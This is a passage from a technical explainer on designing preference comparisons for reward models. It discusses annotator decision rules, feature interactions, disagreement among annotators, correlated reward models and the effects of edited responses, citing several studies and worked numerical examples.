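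There are also reasons to doubt that this approach would recover reward weights. Sixty answers can narrow the distribution in at most 60 of the 200 directions, much as the rank condition requires at least one comparison for each unknown. Different parameters can produce the same rewards, so learning about z does not necessarily reveal the value of length. In a test with labels from many people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which the researchers attribute to disagreement among the annotators. They also say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of those built from modern language models.

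### Writing a response with the desired features

For language, calculating the ideal δ in feature space is easier than writing two responses to the same prompt that differ by that amount. A pair with δ = (4, −4) might compare a 100-word response containing six supporting points with a 300-word response containing two. But Info-Synth can also generate queries that match no natural text, such as one that requires 5.7 supporting points.

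None of these four studies generates text to match a desired δ. Nadagouda and colleagues choose among existing summaries in their text experiment, and their other experiment uses robot parameters, which don't need to be written. Zhou and Biyik use a fixed pool. *Asking Smarter Questions* draws its simulated queries from a bank of trajectories, so it also depends on what the bank contains. In a kitchen demonstration, few trajectories kept a knife away from both a cat and a stove, so comparisons that could teach the robot to balance the two were also rare.

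The driving work comes closest, because a simulator allows a continuous search for a suitable trajectory. To avoid unrealistic queries, Katz and colleagues select two weightings that are both plausible but far apart, then show the best trajectory under each. An experimenter could imitate this by generating many responses and picking the one that scores highest under each weighting. But if the more detailed responses are also longer, the same response may score highest under a weighting that rewards only detail and one that rewards only length. The experimenter would still need to edit the responses to separate detail from length.

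It is more practical to treat the ideal δ as a target than to require an exact match. The experimenter could ask a language model for several edited versions near the target, measure their features, and use those measurements to calculate each pair's information gain. Near misses are often good enough. In the example with a well-known sum and an uncertain difference, an edit that aims for (1, −1) but produces (1, −0.6) still provides 0.09 bits, compared with 0.14 for the target. The update must use the measured δ, because using the intended one would bias the weights.

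Writing the next comparison also takes time, and an annotator may be waiting. Because each comparison has only two possible answers, the experimenter can prepare a follow-up for each answer while the annotator reads the current comparison. Alternatively, annotators can judge a batch of comparisons between updates, but the experimenter then chooses some of them using slightly outdated information.

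Editing can introduce side effects that aren't measured, such as a bulleted list in every detailed short response. These are especially risky here because the procedure keeps requesting the same kind of pair. The distribution would keep narrowing around the biased weights, making a wrong estimate look increasingly certain. Using several editors and formats for the same target makes this error less likely.

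## Whether annotators answer designed comparisons by the same weights

Every design described so far assumes that annotators judge a constructed comparison by the same weights as an ordinary one. If edited pairs give a weight of 0.3 on supporting detail, a developer will want to use that weight to predict how people judge ordinary responses. The prediction could fail even if the edits are perfect and the estimate is precise. Annotators may not follow the Bradley–Terry model, they may value detail differently depending on the rest of the response, they may disagree with one another, or the editing may change what they pay attention to.

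### Annotators may follow a different rule

In the Bradley–Terry model, annotators compare the rewards of the two options they are shown. When the options are short clips of a robot or a game, researchers usually define a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards at its steps, called the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in each clip.

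Suppose every step in a maze gives a reward of −1. In one clip a robot takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so a model based on this sum, called the partial return, predicts an even split. Regret measures how far a clip's decisions fall short of the best possible ones. It is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, which leaves the robot four steps further from the exit than the first does. A Bradley–Terry model based on regret predicts that 98% of people prefer the first clip.

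Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a game where a van drives across a grid, then collected 1,812 preferences between clips from the 50 who understood it. Regret predicted these choices slightly better than partial return did. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to people's actual choices was about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. More persuasively, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position.

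For most comparisons of text this dispute makes no difference. The two rules give identical predictions when both clips start in the same place, finish the task and involve no chance, and two complete answers to the same prompt roughly meet those conditions. A response that asks the user a clarifying question does not, because it leaves the task unfinished. Annotators might prefer it because of the better answer it will lead to, and the reward model would then put a positive weight on asking questions. An experimenter could show half the annotators only the two responses and the other half the finished conversations. If questions have a positive weight only among annotators who saw just the responses, those annotators were judging how they expected the conversation to continue.

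Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, approached the problem from the other side and tried to make people's answers fit the model. They used the same van game and three kinds of intervention:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling participants to use it.
- They trained participants to calculate one of the two quantities and to choose by it.
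- They changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" (for partial return) or reflected "better decision-making" (for regret).

The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, with and without the intervention.

| Intervention | Intended rule | People with, without | Matched without | Matched with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
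| Displayed the quantity | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed the quantity | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
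| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying or teaching a rule usually had a large effect, while changing the question had a clear effect only for partial return. Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the van to a random place, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people count lucky outcomes, but the answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck.

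The results of the smaller experiments call for some caution. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first rewording experiment for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 in the untrained group but only 1 of 11 in the group that learned regret, so the remaining groups may differ in more than their training. The significance tests also treat the roughly 500 answers in each group as independent, although they came from nine or ten people.

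The training probably didn't help to measure preferences. After learning about partial return, participants answered "Which path has the highest score so far?", which is a question about arithmetic rather than preference. Asked how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was better, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). People trained on regret gave their rule 6.3. So the partial-return group mostly applied a rule that they only partly accepted.

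Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their reward without changing the reward itself. That is a fair description of their experiments, because they had taught every participant what the reward was. But annotators of text bring their own values, so it is hard to tell from their answers whether an instruction has changed how they express those values or replaced them. Even ordinary annotation may have this problem. Their paper cites studies in which people answered differently when they believed an AI system would learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm.

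An experimenter can partly separate a change in annotators' consistency from a change in their relative weights by assigning instructions at random and comparing the ratios of the weights. With the running example's weights of 0.3 on detail and 0.7 on length, 57.4% of annotators prefer one more supporting point and 66.8% prefer 50 more words. If an instruction only makes annotators twice as consistent, both weights double and the figures rise to 64.6% and 80.2%. If only the first figure rises, the instruction has made detail count for more relative to length.

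Getting people to follow the assumed rule doesn't guarantee a better reward. In the training experiment, answers based on partial return produced worse rewards than answers from untrained people did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a failure of identifiability. A constant added to the reward for every step cancels out when two clips have the same number of steps, just as a prompt's topic cancels out of δ. But the constant can completely change the best behaviour. For example, a van that earns a point for every step does best by never finishing its delivery.

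### The value of a feature may depend on the others

When the value of detail depends on the rest of the response, detail has no single weight, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest averaging its effect over the other features. Social scientists usually report this same measure, called the average marginal component effect, in conjoint experiments. In these experiments, people choose between profiles, such as two job applicants, whose attributes the researcher has randomised.

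The dependence on the design is easiest to see on the reward scale. Suppose that a response either has supporting detail or doesn't, and is either well organised or not. Detail has a weight of 0.2 on its own, and the combination of detail and good organisation adds another 0.6. If a share q of the responses in the experiment are well organised, the average effect of detail is

0.2 + 0.6q.

The last column repeats the calculation for annotators who mildly dislike detail in a badly organised response.

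| Share of responses that are well organised | Average effect, own weight 0.2 | Average effect, own weight −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.34 |

In the last column, two experimenters could ask the same annotators and disagree about whether people like detail at all. A linear model without the interaction gives much the same averages, as it did for different mixes of prompts.

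Conjoint researchers usually measure the effect in percentage points, which also makes the average effect depend on the competing responses, even when the features don't interact. Suppose detail always adds exactly 1 to the reward. It then raises the chance of winning from 50% to 73% for a response that is otherwise as good as its competitor, but only from 88% to 95% for one that is already ahead by 2.

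The best reply is that an experimenter can measure how the weight on detail varies with organisation, then calculate the average weight for any mix of responses. Suppose 90% of ordinary responses are well organised. The experimenter can collect 1,000 labels on pairs that differ only in detail, half from well-organised responses and half from badly organised ones. This estimates the interaction between detail and organisation with a standard error of 0.13. Weighting the two results 90 to 10 gives an average weight on detail of 0.74 for ordinary responses, with a standard error of 0.087. Splitting the labels 90 to 10 from the start would reduce that error to 0.068 but raise the standard error of the interaction to 0.21. An even split therefore loses little precision on the average, provided the experimenter reweights the results.

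Reweighting works only for interactions that the experimenter thought of. Ten features have 45 possible pairwise interactions, and the list may omit other relevant features. Missing features cause bias, for which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite 2023 work by the political scientists Fong and Grimmer on latent features in texts.

To check whether an important interaction is missing, the experimenter can draw a random sample of responses from ordinary use and add detail to each. Every other feature, measured or not, then appears about as often as it does in practice. In the example, the reweighted estimates predict that 67.6% of annotators will prefer the more detailed version, while the unweighted average for an even mix predicts 62%. If the true figure is far from 67.6%, the value of detail probably also depends on something else.

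### Annotators may disagree with one another

Suppose half of the annotators have a weight of +2 on technical detail and the other half have −2. When one response has one more unit of detail, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose it. Overall they split evenly, exactly as they would if everybody had a weight of 0. Using responses that differ more in detail doesn't change this, because the two groups' percentages always add up to 100. An experimenter who pools the answers would wrongly conclude that annotators don't care about technical detail.

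A developer who has to give everyone the same response may be content with the average weight, which here really is 0. But pooled answers generally don't give the average weight. If 70% of annotators have a weight of +2 and 30% have −2, the average is 0.8, but pairs that differ by one unit would give an estimate of 0.63, and pairs that differ by three units would give 0.28. As the difference grows, the share preferring more technical detail levels off at 70%, and the Bradley–Terry model can fit this only with a smaller weight. Optimal designs tend to use large differences, so they can make a divided population look nearly indifferent.

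This levelling-off also suggests that annotators weigh technicality differently. If they all shared a weight of 0.63, 87% would choose a response that was three units more technical, but only 70% of the divided population do. Careless answers, or a feature whose value stops growing, could also cause a plateau, so it doesn't prove that annotators disagree.

Asking the same person more than once is a much better test. Suppose each person compares two pairs whose responses differ by the same amount. If everyone were indifferent, a person's two answers would match half of the time, or for about 25 of 50 people. If half of the people had a weight of +2 and the other half −2, the answers would match 79% of the time, or for about 40 of 50 people. With five answers from each person, going by the majority would put 98.6% of people in the right group. The pairs should use different texts so that people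 can't repeat an answer from memory. The more technical response should appear on a random side, because someone who always picks the left-hand response would otherwise look consistent.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models the rewards of responses as varying from person to person according to a joint normal distribution. The means describe how good the responses are overall, and the covariances describe whether people who like one response also tend to like another. The paper proves that, for three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances give exactly the same pooled results for every pair. In the simplest case, where all the means are equal, every pair splits evenly whatever the covariances are.

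Asking people to choose the best of three responses removes this limit. The paper proves that unlimited three-way choices identify both the means and the covariances, apart from changes of level and scale that never affect a choice. For example, suppose two responses are technical and one is plain, and again half of the annotators have +2 and half have −2. Annotators split evenly on every pair. In a three-way choice, however, those who like technical detail divide their votes between two responses, while most of those who dislike it choose the plain one. The plain response wins 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent.

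The theorem applies to choices pooled without regard to who made them, so it doesn't rule out learning from one person's repeated answers. It also places no restriction on the covariances. A model with a few named features restricts them heavily, which is why pairs of different sizes could reveal something about the 70–30 population. The paper includes an algorithm with a guaranteed error, but the guarantee is too loose for planning an experiment. The required number of labels includes a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ordering of any three responses. Since three responses have six orderings, γ is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 6²⁴, about 5 × 10¹⁸.

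The practical gains have been modest so far. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested how well each model could use a person's ranking of four items to predict that person's choice between two others. In a simulation with strong correlations and equal means, the model trained on three-way choices was right 79% of the time, while the one trained on pairs did no better than guessing. On a dataset of sushi preferences, the three-way model scored 68%, compared with 66% for a model that ignores correlations. On film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, the three-way model and the one that ignores correlations were within about a percentage point of each other. The researchers explain that some items in these datasets are more popular than others, which leaves less for correlations to predict.

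The correlations did affect which items went well together. Under the model without correlations, the best menu of two kinds of sushi was tuna and fatty tuna. Under the model trained on three-way choices, it was tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who don't like tuna. A developer who shows users two responses could use correlations to choose the pair.

Disagreement among annotators can even make the ranking of two responses depend on which others the experimenter adds. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) that averaging over unrecorded differences between people amounts to a Borda count, which scores each response by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time, but B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the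 time. B therefore has the higher Borda score when all three pairs are equally common. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those pairs would also rank B first, whereas one fitted only to comparisons between A and B would rank A first.

### Edited responses may draw attention to the edit

People rarely see two responses that are identical except that one contains an extra example. Because the example is the only difference, annotators may give it more weight than they would in ordinary responses, where they might not even notice it. This could happen even with a perfect edit. An imperfect edit may also make the response seem odd, so that annotators react to the oddness instead of the example.

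Making a feature conspicuous may change its influence on choices, though the evidence is indirect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each clip's partial return without telling participants to use it, and the share of choices that matched it rose from 48.6% to 75.3%. A number on a screen is more explicit than a difference between two texts, so editing a text may well have a smaller effect. The participants also knew that the number measured success in the game, whereas nobody tells annotators that an extra example makes a response better.

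Pairs that change several features at once provide a more direct test, since no single feature stands out. Suppose annotators give detail a weight of 0.6 when it is the only difference and 0.3 otherwise. Then 64.6% choose the more detailed response when only detail changes, δ = (1, 0). When length changes too, 73.1% choose it for δ = (1, 1) and 40.1% for δ = (1, −1), which together give a weight of 0.3 for detail. Collecting 800 labels on single-feature pairs and 800 on two-feature pairs would give about an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy. Half of the single-feature pairs should compare short responses and half long ones, so that an ordinary interaction between detail and length would affect both estimates equally and couldn't be mistaken for an effect of attention.

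To test for oddness, the experimenter can ask a language model to rewrite a response without changing any measured feature, then have annotators compare the rewrite with the original. Since δ = 0, they should split evenly. If only 45% choose the rewrite, something about rewritten text lowers its reward by 0.2, two-thirds of the value of a supporting point in the running example. Distinguishing 45% from 50% would take around 1,000 labels. As before, comparing two rewrites should cancel most of any penalty.

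Annotators could also explain their choices, which might reveal that a response struck them as padded or artificial. But with only two options, it is easy to make the right choice for the wrong reason. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing between two responses. When a judge chose the response that people preferred, its critique was still flawed 20–30% of the time, as measured by comparison with human critiques. These results may not carry over to people, but they are a reason to be careful about using such a judge to screen edited pairs.

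Another approach is to have each annotator rate only one response, chosen at random from the original and the edited version, and then compare the average ratings. Annotators can't see what the edit changed, and the task is closer to ordinary use, where people usually read one response at a time. But people use rating scales differently, and a side-by-side choice removes that variation, so separate ratings may need many more annotators. A small experiment of this kind could still check a larger set of pairwise comparisons. If adding an example clearly makes a response win side by side but doesn't change its separate ratings, and there are enough ratings to detect a difference of the expected size, the example's weight in the pairs probably comes from showing the two versions together.
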